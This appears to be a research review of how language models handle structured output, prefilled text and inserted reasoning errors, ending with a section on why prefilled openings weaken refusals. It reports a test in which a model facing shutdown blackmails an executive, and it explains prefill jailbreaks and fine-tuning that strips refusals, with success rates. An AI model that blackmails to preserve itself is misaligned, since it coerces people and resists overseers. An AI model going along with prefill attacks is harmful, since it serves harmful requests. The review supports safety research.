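Claude Opus 4.7, the newest closed model in these experiments, scored 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% with Fan's JSON schema on 133 problems from the AIME, a difficult maths competition. Ten answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Accuracy did fall significantly on the AIME and a set of science questions combined, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the results. With extended thinking, the AIME score under the JSON schema rose to 94.7%.

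The three studies are compatible if the loss from a required format depends on the model, how hard the questions are and how much extra writing the schema requires. Yuan and colleagues combined mostly easy questions with a two-field schema, so they had little chance of finding a large loss. Lee and colleagues used harder questions and found moderate losses in open models. Fan combined hard questions with a long schema and found the largest losses. A direct test would run the same models on the same questions while varying the schema and the token limit separately. It would also need questions that the strongest models get wrong fairly often.

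### When structure helps

Some required formats improve reasoning. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), models had to write a structured summary of the possible causal relationships before deciding whether a causal claim followed. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 77.5 to 86.5 on a 100-point scale that combines the accuracy and completeness of its "yes" answers. Writing the summary made the models work through part of the problem, which a generic JSON wrapper doesn't do.

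A required format can also keep a model from answering without reasoning first. In free-form answers to the logic puzzles, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without any reasoning 16% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that a compulsory reasoning field prevented these guesses, and this accounts for most of the model's gains on those puzzles.

Masking is most useful when the format is part of the task. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as filling in JSON objects, extracting data from a receipt and calling functions. Masking made every output valid. It also raised the average score for correct content from 77% to 99% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Much of the improvement came from preventing simple errors, such as writing a price as text instead of a number.

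The mask couldn't add an action that the model left out. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model called only the search function, with or without masking, because the schema accepted a single call. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model made both calls under one of the masks and received full marks, but its email body contained only the numbers 1 to 5.

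## How does a model continue text it did not write?

A model conditions on prefilled tokens exactly as it does on tokens it generated, so the same text leads to the same next-token probabilities whoever wrote it. But text from elsewhere usually contains more tokens that the model would rarely have chosen, and post-trained models tend to spread their probability over more possible next tokens after such text.

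### How an unlikely token leaves a trace

At each position in the text, a transformer computes numbers called activations and uses them to calculate the probabilities for the next token. A mechanism called attention lets later positions use the activations from earlier ones. When the model processes a new token, it can therefore use both the token and information about what it had predicted for that position.

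The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

S = −ln p(token)

In the earlier yes-or-no example, the surprise is 0.05 nats for "No" and 3.0 nats for "Yes". Entropy is the average surprise of tokens drawn from the prediction, which here is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.0, or about 0.2 nats.

When a model writes freely at a temperature of 1, the surprise of its tokens equals, on average, the entropy of its predictions. Another writer's text follows different probabilities and is usually more surprising to the model. It can also be less surprising, for example if a prefill consists of the model's most likely token at every step.

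A single surprising token doesn't show whether the model wrote a text, because the model sometimes samples unlikely tokens. But if the total surprise over a longer passage is far higher than expected from the model's entropy, it is very unlikely that the model wrote it.

Some direct evidence shows that models use their earlier activations in this way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. It did so less often if the researchers had added that word's activation pattern at positions before the forced answer, but adding the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. The model's judgment therefore depended partly on stored activations that it could not have reconstructed from the words alone. Such information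 may not show up in the reply. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear internal signs that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had detected a similar change, even while its written answers denied it.

### Entropy on a model's own text and on other text

Asvin G. and Lindsey report that post-trained models from several families have 3 to 4 times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. Their comparison of chat replies with web text, described earlier, changed both the author and the kind of writing, so they ran a more controlled test. Five models answered 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work, and read one another's answers.

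One of the five models wrote each answer, so the text was foreign to the other four. If one model's answers were more predictable, entropy should fall in all five models. A drop that depends on whether the model wrote the text needs another explanation. Asvin G. and Lindsey also used base models as a control, because more predictable text should lower entropy in those models too. They attribute the drop on a model's own text to post-training.

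The effect grows with model size. It was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. Post-trained models start with such low entropy that a large ratio can correspond to a small absolute change. For example, a rise in entropy from 0.1 to 0.4 nats is fourfold, but it is equivalent to going from an even choice among 1.1 tokens to an even choice among 1.5.

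*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar pattern in older models, comparing base models with versions trained on human preferences. On its own text, a preference-trained model gave its most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models stayed below 0.7 on both their own text and human writing. On human writing, the preference-trained models were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so, which means post-training had not made them confident about text in general.

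Asvin G. and Lindsey traced the effect through the training of OLMo-3, an open model. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation were enough to produce some of the effect. The first trains a model to imitate example answers, and the second trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The result is surprising because neither method requires the model to continue its own output during training.

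They suggest that post-training makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its replies contain more low-surprise tokens, which lower its entropy further. They say their evidence on training is incomplete, and reinforcement learning on a model's own replies might produce a different kind of recognition.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how training stages changed the overall predictability of models' replies. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the effective number of next-token choices by 42%, while preference training reduced it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect. These figures don't measure how differently the models treat text by other writers.

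### Could style or easier text explain the gap?

Post-trained models write less varied text, which might make that text easier to predict. Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the sampling so that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's text was about as varied as its base version's. The base model was still less confident than the chat model, even on text it had written by always choosing the most likely token, so low variety can't explain the whole gap in confidence.

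Style is harder to rule out. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the drop was strongest in the assistant's turn and when the model had its default assistant persona rather than a character assigned by a system prompt. The model could be responding to familiar phrasing, to the persona, or to a match with what it had been about to write, and they suspect a mixture of these.

Studies of models as judges offer indirect evidence, because judges often prefer their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) argues that this happens because judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that surprises them little on average, whoever wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) grouped answers by perplexity and still found self-preference in the quarter with the lowest perplexity. On a scale where 1 means no bias, it measured 1.48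 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues by having judges assess selections instead of written answers. Judges' preference for their own selections was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and each judge's severity. Familiar wording therefore probably contributes to judges' preference for their own answers, though a judge's score doesn't measure its entropy as it continues a text.

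### How surprise changes the next prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested the effect of a single token. They kept the preceding text fixed, appended one token from the model's prediction, and measured the entropy of the prediction that followed. They repeated this with 20 tokens, ranging from the most likely to fairly unlikely ones. If H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it and S its surprise, the results roughly fitted a straight line:

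(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Multiplying both sides by H makes the two parts easier to read:

H′ − H ≈ a × (S − H) + β × H

The number a measures how strongly entropy responds to a token that is more or less surprising than expected. It was similar for a chat model at the start of a reply, the same model reading web text without a chat template, and a base model reading web text. The number β is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. It was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative at the start of the chat model's reply.

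If a is 0.2, β is −0.3 and entropy starts at 1 nat, a token with a surprise of 1 nat would lower the entropy to 0.7 nats, while one with a surprise of 4 nats would raise it to 1.3. With β at zero, as for web text, the results would be 1.0 and 1.6. On these figures, post-training tends to make entropy fall during a chat reply, and a surprising prefill counteracts this. The chat measurements come only from the first token of a reply, so β may well change later in the reply.

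This shows that surprising tokens raise entropy, but not which part of the network is responsible. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore sorted positions by the surprise of the latest token and averaged the activations in each group. Shifting the activations towards a high-surprise average, without changing the text, raised entropy, and shifting them towards a low-surprise average lowered it.

The network also has activation patterns that track its entropy, but they seem to have little influence on that entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey shifted these patterns across a range of 0.93 nats, and the actual entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so the comparison isn't exact. Surprise explains only part of the gap between the model's own text and text it did not write, and nobody has traced how the network turns the surprise signal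 into a wider spread of probability.

Yang and colleagues tested the same idea by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a reply with random ones. Entropy jumped when the model began generating and generally fell as it continued from its own text. This happened in both base and post-trained models, although the result for one small Qwen model was unclear. Post-trained models returned to low entropy sooner than base models. Random tokens are much stranger than a fluent prefill, so the size of the jump is a poor guide to what happens in ordinary use.

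Unexpected text can also raise entropy when it isn't presented as the model's own. In another of their tests, a model planned a warehouse robot's next move after receiving a message from its environment. Entropy was higher when the message reported a blocked corridor than when it reported that everything was going to plan. The difference was smaller in the more heavily post-trained models, and sometimes close to zero.

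### Settling on a topic before the first word

A prefill can also conflict with a choice the model has already made. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and asked similar questions about sports, philosophers, inventions and other subjects. They collected 50 replies to each of eight questions. On every question, the post-trained version concentrated on fewer topics than the base version.

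Narrow preferences don't prove that a model makes its choice before the first word, since it might write a general opening and only then pick pizza. But Dong, Zhou and colleagues predicted features of a whole reply from the activations at the prompt, including its length, the characters in a story and the final answer to a multiple-choice question (*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, 2025). Asvin G. and Lindsey also replaced the stored activations for a vague question with those for a specific one, which changed whether the model later reported that someone had prefilled its reply.

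Post-trained models also seem to fix some of their wording in advance. Li and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts and found that, on average, about a quarter of a preference-trained model's replies shared a passage roughly a sentence long. These passages often appeared in the same order, with more varied text between them, even when the researchers matched the overall variety of the model's writing to that of a comparison model.

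Asvin G. and Lindsey tested what happens when a prefill departs from the chosen topic. They asked the model to describe haggis, kept the opening words of its answer, "Haggis is", and placed them after the vaguer question about a food. For all eight subjects, the post-trained model's entropy over tokens 6 to 300 of the reply was higher after the vague question than after the specific one. In the base model, entropy was lower after the vague question, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a choice that was still open.

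The model had written the prefill itself in both conditions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the difference. But the questions differed, and a vague question may leave more to say even once the topic is fixed. The base model's result counts against this explanation, though base models may also respond to questions differently. A cleaner test would keep the vague question and compare a prefill naming the food the model usually picks with one naming a food it rarely picks.

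### When a model's own text was the unfamiliar kind

Before post-training became common, researchers worried that models would have trouble continuing their own text rather than someone else's. Developers train base models by teacher forcing, in which the model always predicts the next token from real text. In use, the model has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes this mismatch, called exposure bias, and the worry that early mistakes lead to later ones.

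Researchers disagreed about how much exposure bias mattered. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, compared a model's continuations of real text with its continuations of its own text. The continuations of real text were better, but the difference was limited and didn't seem to grow as the model wrote more. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors do accumulate and argued that perplexity, the usual measure of prediction quality, doesn't capture this accumulation.

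Another way to look for the problem is to track a model's entropy as it generates text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that entropy drifted upward in GPT-2 and an older type of network. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same drift in base models with up to about 70 billion parameters, over outputs of up to 1,024 tokens. It compared each model's entropy with its average surprisal on human text. The two should match if the model is well calibrated, but entropy was much higher, and the gap widened as the output grew.

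Larger models were only slightly better on stories and encyclopedia articles, but they improved more on program code. At the rate typical of ordinary text, reducing the gap to a tenth of its size would take about ten billion times as much training data. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes draws a token that hardly ever appeared in its training data, and then has to continue from unfamiliar text. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, lowered entropy but made the models worse at predicting human text.

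Some studies find that entropy in base models stays flat or falls instead of rising. Asvin G. and Lindsey found it roughly flat in 20 continuations by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at a temperature of 1, and falling at lower temperatures. Yang and colleagues found that it usually fell when they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Low temperatures and this cutoff both remove surprising tokens, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The flat result at a temperature of 1 may be due to the smaller sample or the choice of model.

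### What higher entropy means for the answer

Higher entropy makes replies sampled from the same prompt more varied. Suppose a model's most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at every step. The model would choose the most likely token at each of the first 100 steps in about 37% of replies. If a prefill lowered the probability to 0.97, this would happen in about 5%. If the decoder always takes the most likely token, higher entropy doesn't change the reply unless a different token becomes the most likely.

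A less likely token can still be a reasonable choice. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined more than a million tokens of model reasoning and found that the highest-entropy tokens typically linked one logical step to the next, where several ways forward may be reasonable, while the lowest-entropy tokens tended to complete a word or phrase. A rise in entropy could therefore mean that the model is confused, or just that it has several good ways to continue.

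Text that a model did not write can improve its answer. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), models continued partial reasoning written by other models, and longer portions generally helped more. The benefit depended on the task and on whether the model could keep reasoning before answering. On competition maths and logic puzzles, models forced to answer immediately did poorly until they were given most of the other model's reasoning.

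The content of the inserted text can matter more than its origin. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as each word came up. They replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones and varied how many contained errors. Accuracy on the hundredth turn fell as the share of errors rose. The effect persisted in larger models but was largely absent in models that reasoned before answering.

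The researchers wrote both the correct and the faulty histories, so the loss can't be explained only by the model continuing text it didn't write. Surprise may have contributed, since a wrong total is more surprising than a right one, but a model could equally have treated the errors as a pattern to continue. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Yang and colleagues report large drops in accuracy even when the inserted text is the model's own. They cut the model's replies to multiple-choice questions after 25 or 200 tokens and let it write new endings. They interpret the drops as a sign that the model had committed to a particular line of reasoning. But if a model writes both the opening and the new ending under the same sampling settings, the combined reply has the same distribution as an ordinary one, so its average accuracy should be the same. The drops probably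 came from another part of the set-up, such as a difference in settings or in which replies were long enough to cut.

Measuring entropy therefore can't replace checking the answers directly. Most of Asvin G. and Lindsey's entropy measurements also come from simple questions and from models well behind the current best. AI agents constantly switch between their own words and text from files, websites and other programs, and nobody yet knows what happens to the difference between own and foreign text when the two alternate so often.

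## Can a model recover from a mistake placed in its own reasoning?

A model can often recover from a mistake placed in its own turn, but this depends heavily on its training. Models trained to reason at length before answering usually correct a single wrong step. Other chat models often continue as if the mistake were right, even when they would correct the same mistake in a user's message.

### The same error in two places

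*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how a model responds to an error in its own turn and to the same error in the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the inserted text gives the answer as 3. The model ends its reply there when the text is in its own turn, but replies that the answer is 2 when the text is in the user's message.

A model that corrects the error in the user's message clearly knows enough to correct it. Tsui measures how much of this ability disappears when the error moves to the model's turn:

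blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after the same error in its own turn, its blind spot is 75%.

The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school maths solutions into which another model had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had made themselves. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not trained to reason, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that accepted prefills.

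Moving the error also changes what the model has to do next, because it must reply to a user's message but can stop after a finished answer in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation. The gap therefore doesn't prove that models accept an error more readily because it is in their own words.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. Tsui attributes this to training data. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm", which often introduce a correction. In OpenThoughts3, a collection of model-written reasoning, the median example contained 170. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a similar collection, its blind spot on the altered school maths problems fell from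 97% to 35%. More than 98% of the training examples weren't about maths, so the model probably learned a habit of checking its work rather than new maths.

### What the word "Wait" does

Tsui also added the word "Wait" right after the inserted error, without further training the models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sets of problems. The last column is for the reasoning version of each model, such as DeepSeek-R1 for DeepSeek-V3.

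| Model | Error only | Error followed by "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The word reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

A forced "Wait" works in the same way as the forced "Yes" in the earlier example. Let w be the probability that the model would write "Wait" at that point by itself, a its accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it writes something else:

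Accuracy without forcing: w × a + (1 − w) × b

Accuracy with "Wait" forced: a

Gain from forcing: (1 − w) × (a − b)

Suppose a model writes "Wait" 2% of the time, and is right in 85% of those cases and 10% of the others. Forcing it to write "Wait" every time raises its overall accuracy from 11.5% to 85%. The word adds no knowledge, but it makes a rare and useful continuation happen every time. Forcing it helps little if the model already writes "Wait" often, or if writing it doesn't make a right answer more likely.

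Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a chat model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui also looked for the cause in the activations of two small models. They differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's own turn. Shifting them towards the user-message pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that people tend to reconsider after such words.

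### Unhelpful thoughts

Reasoning models did much worse in a study by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* The main tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers began each model's private reasoning with one of four kinds of text:

- rambling with no information about the problem
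- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the actual question

When asked whether these thoughts were useful, most of the models recognised the first three kinds as unhelpful, but they were much worse at spotting wrong solutions. But all four kinds lowered accuracy when they were already in the model's reasoning, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

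The recognition task was easier in one respect, because the prompt named the flaw to look for. For unrelated reasoning, the prompt asked whether the text had solved the given question or a different one. A model gets no such reminder while it is solving a problem.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the inserted text was only the first tenth of an unrelated line of reasoning. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures. The model continued the unrelated reasoning in 28 of them and stopped to check itself in 29, but it checked only steps within the wrong problem.

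Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after wrong solutions and after complete solutions to the altered question. Even then, the models were at most about half as accurate as when they started from scratch.

### Reasoning with one altered step

Other studies found much better recovery. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, then used another model to insert a mistake. In the question about Eliza's overtime pay described earlier, the mistake changed her overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times her normal rate. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the problem gives 1.2, and corrected the calculation.

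They also gave every model the same set of altered openings by a different model. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Model | No alteration | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

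Silver and colleagues emphasise that models not trained to reason can correct themselves. But the two 70-billion-parameter models failed more than half the time, which is still compatible with a large blind spot. QwQ, an early reasoning model, recovered far less often from another model's opening. It tended to begin its usual self-checking only if the opening was in a style similar to its own. DeepSeek-R1 hardly depended on the style.

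In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a larger test with nine reasoning models. They took each model's correct reasoning, cut it at one of five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the last step before the cut. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated line of reasoning. The model then wrote eight continuations, and they counted it as recovered if at least five were correct.

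Most models recovered almost every time, although changes near the beginning of the reasoning did more damage. Recovery could take a lot of extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer on average.

Having another model reword all the reasoning up to the cut caused the most consistent loss in maths, even though the content stayed correct. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the reworded text and 8% in what the original model wrote next. For most models, the reasoning also became much shorter. The models seem to have copied the more confident style and checked less, though rewording changes other features of the text too.

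### Length and position of the insertion

These results differ from the unhelpful-thoughts study mainly in how much of its own reasoning the model writes before the insertion. Yang and colleagues put the foreign text at the beginning, before the model had written anything about the real question, and many of their full-length insertions ended with a finished answer. Von Recum and colleagues criticise this set-up as less realistic and closer to an attack on the prompt. In their own test, the model had always written some correct reasoning before the changed step, except when they reworded everything.

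They also made recovery easier by keeping only problems that all the models had solved. This ensures that the insertion caused the failures, but the results may not apply to problems that are difficult for a model.

Their tests with "Wait" also suggest that position matters. On logic problems, adding the word after the start of an unrelated line of reasoning raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the insertion came 10% of the way through the original reasoning, and by 6.7 points at 90%. For most other changes to the reasoning, the gain was at most about three points, which is what the formula above would predict for models that already express doubt unprompted. After a correct step by another model, adding the word changed the rate by less than one point, so prompting needless doubt did little harm.

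### Right answers after uncorrected reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer without correcting its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the model's private reasoning. In one example, the error carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the visible answer was the correct $18.

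On the altered GSM8K problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, gave the right visible answer while their reasoning was still wrong in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer after wrong reasoning in 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues interpret this as hidden error detection. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again when it writes the visible answer. They tested this explanation by hiding the question and, separately, by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted both times, but neither test rules out recalculation. The reasoning usually repeats the facts of the problem, so the model can work from those when the question is hidden, and an opening phrase doesn't prevent it from recalculating.

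The models' activations provide better evidence of error detection. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between answers that followed uncorrected errors and answers that followed correct reasoning. Adding this difference to the models' activations made them better at finding mistakes in other tasks, and subtracting it made them worse.

Models rarely recovered this way when no error had been inserted. On the original GSM8K problems, a right answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of all cases, partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. When it was wrong, the answer was still right 5% to 11% of the time, far below the rate for inserted errors. The problems a model gets wrong by itself are probably harder for it, so it is less likely to solve them on a second try.

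### Mistakes the model would make itself

An inserted error can be easier to correct than one the model made itself, because it often falls at a step the model would have got right. When the error is the model's own, repeating the calculation may well produce the same wrong result.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They inserted errors into worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, and trained the models to announce each mistake and correct it. They then compared how the models handled artificial errors and natural ones, which the same base models had made after training only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it corrected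 99% of the artificial errors and 40% of the natural ones.

For more than 95% of the natural multiplication errors, the program that generated artificial errors reproduced the exact wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries, so the artificial errors weren't simply of the wrong kind. When a model detected a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step. The models were very small and the tasks narrow, but the result is a reason to doubt recovery rates based on inserted errors.

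Tsui's results support this. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to correct the rest, in which case moving the errors to another turn couldn't help. The 64.5% blind spot therefore describes inserted errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as the rate at which models miss their own mistakes in practice.

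An unlikely mistake isn't always easier to correct. *SCOPE*, a 2026 paper on training small models with larger ones, had a 7-billion-parameter model continue wrong reasoning by a weaker model. The stronger model recovered more often, by a margin of up to 19.4%, from the reasoning it found least surprising than from the reasoning it found most surprising. Very surprising reasoning may be too muddled to build on, and text a model didn't write raises its entropy, as described earlier. Harder problems could also explain the result, since they could lead to both more surprising reasoning and fewer recoveries.

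Inserting "Wait" also helps less when the failure arose naturally. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut failed attempts at competition maths problems at ten points and let Qwen3-4B try again from each. It often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at later ones. Inserting "Wait", "turtle" or an instruction to try another way made little difference compared with simply continuing. The same text worked much better as a new user message.

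A token limit may explain part of this advantage. The old and new text had to fit together within the original limit, and some models often ran out of space before answering. The new message also ended the private reasoning, and in the final version of the method it included an instruction to resolve the problem concisely. Jeon and colleagues found that their method beat the best competing method by 16.2 points under the original limit but by only 4.9 points when they doubled it.

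### Hand-written and resampled sentences

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by having the model write the insertion. *Thought Branches* samples many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and keeps those with the desired meaning, such as doubt about the current plan. Without this selection, resampling wouldn't change the average outcome.

In one test, a fictional company plans to shut down a model, and the model finds emails about an executive's affair. To learn which sentences would stop the model from blackmailing the executive, the researchers compared resampled sentences with hand-written ones, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model had written in a different context.

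Resampled sentences greatly reduced the rate of blackmail, sometimes eliminating it, while the other three kinds had average effects close to zero. The models ignored about a quarter of the foreign sentences and 11% of the resampled ones. A researcher who tried only hand-written sentences might have concluded that doubt in the reasoning doesn't influence the decision.

The resampled sentences may also have worked better because they were specific enough to address the plan the model had just described, whereas a general "But I'm not sure" can refer to anything. The researchers also tried using the model's token probabilities to help choose words, but the resulting sentences still had less effect than resampled ones.

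In maths, the models ignored 32% of the resampled sentences but only 9% of the hand-written ones, although the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect on the next steps. A correction in maths may depend less on its context, since 3 + 4 = 7 is true wherever it appears. Hand-written insertions can therefore understate how much reasoning influences a decision. Inserted arithmetic errors can also make a model seem better at correcting its own mistakes than it is.

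## Why does a prefilled opening weaken refusals, and what restores them?

A prefilled opening weakens refusals because safety training mostly changes how a model starts its reply, and a prefill replaces that start. Once a reply starts with compliance, many models continue it much as they would have without safety training. Further training helps against short prefills. Software that intervenes during generation works against both short and long ones, but anyone can run an open model without it.

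### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies were harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases.

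The researchers then tested whether such phrases could make a model safe without safety training. The base version of the same model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced its replies to open with a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, people who refuse a request rarely go on to fulfil it, so a base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

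Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a safety-trained model and its base version at each token of harmful answers. It was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, which suggests that safety training mainly changes the model's predictions at the start of a response.

The factorisation shows why this leaves a gap:

p(harmful reply | x) = p(compliant opening | x) × p(harmful continuation | x, compliant opening)

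Suppose a trained model opens compliantly in 1% of its replies to harmful requests, and 90% of those replies go on to give harmful content. Without a prefill, 0.9% of its replies are harmful. A prefill forces the compliant opening every time, so the rate rises to 90%. If training had also reduced the rate of harmful content after a compliant opening to 5%, then 5% of prefilled replies would be harmful.

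With a five-token prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful replies 42.1% of the time. A forty-token prefill raised this to 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five tokens.

The first few tokens of a reply also matter when someone fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions, applied mainly to the first five tokens, that share was 4.6%.

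The weakness was still widespread two years later. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested more than 20 prefill strategies and found that they worked consistently against all the major models with downloadable weights, although some large reasoning models resisted generic prefills.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

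Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the examples that models learn from. People who write model replies for training have no reason to start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies, but a model that has learned to refuse at the start hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

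Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, look for the cause in the training calculation. Training adds up a loss for every token and adjusts the network's parameters using the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each parameter. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal for two reasons. Early tokens depend on less preceding text, so less of the signal is lost. They also influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive contributions from many parts of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only to its own part.

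A simpler calculation leads to the same pattern. The network gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a training token with probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the gradient has size 0.98. It might then give each later word a probability of 0.95, which reduces the gradient to 0.05, so training has little left to change after the opening.

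Both explanations predict the large early gradients that Qi and colleagues observed when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, so their measurement can't show which one is right. The simpler explanation requires only that the base model can already finish a refusal, not that any signal is lost along the reply.

Bach and colleagues also count "base-favoured" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They found about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in benign ones at the start of a reply, and about 35 and 25 later in the reply. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words. The counts are weak evidence of unfinished training because probabilities add up to one, so any two models that differ will each favour some tokens. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some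 of the differences may come from the change of release.

Bach and colleagues provide better evidence from an intervention. They lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to how strongly the base model favoured it. With a four-token prefill, this cut harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%, while scores on most ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than two points. The safety effect in the later part of the reply could evidently be strengthened, but the method requires running two models at once.

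### What happens inside the model

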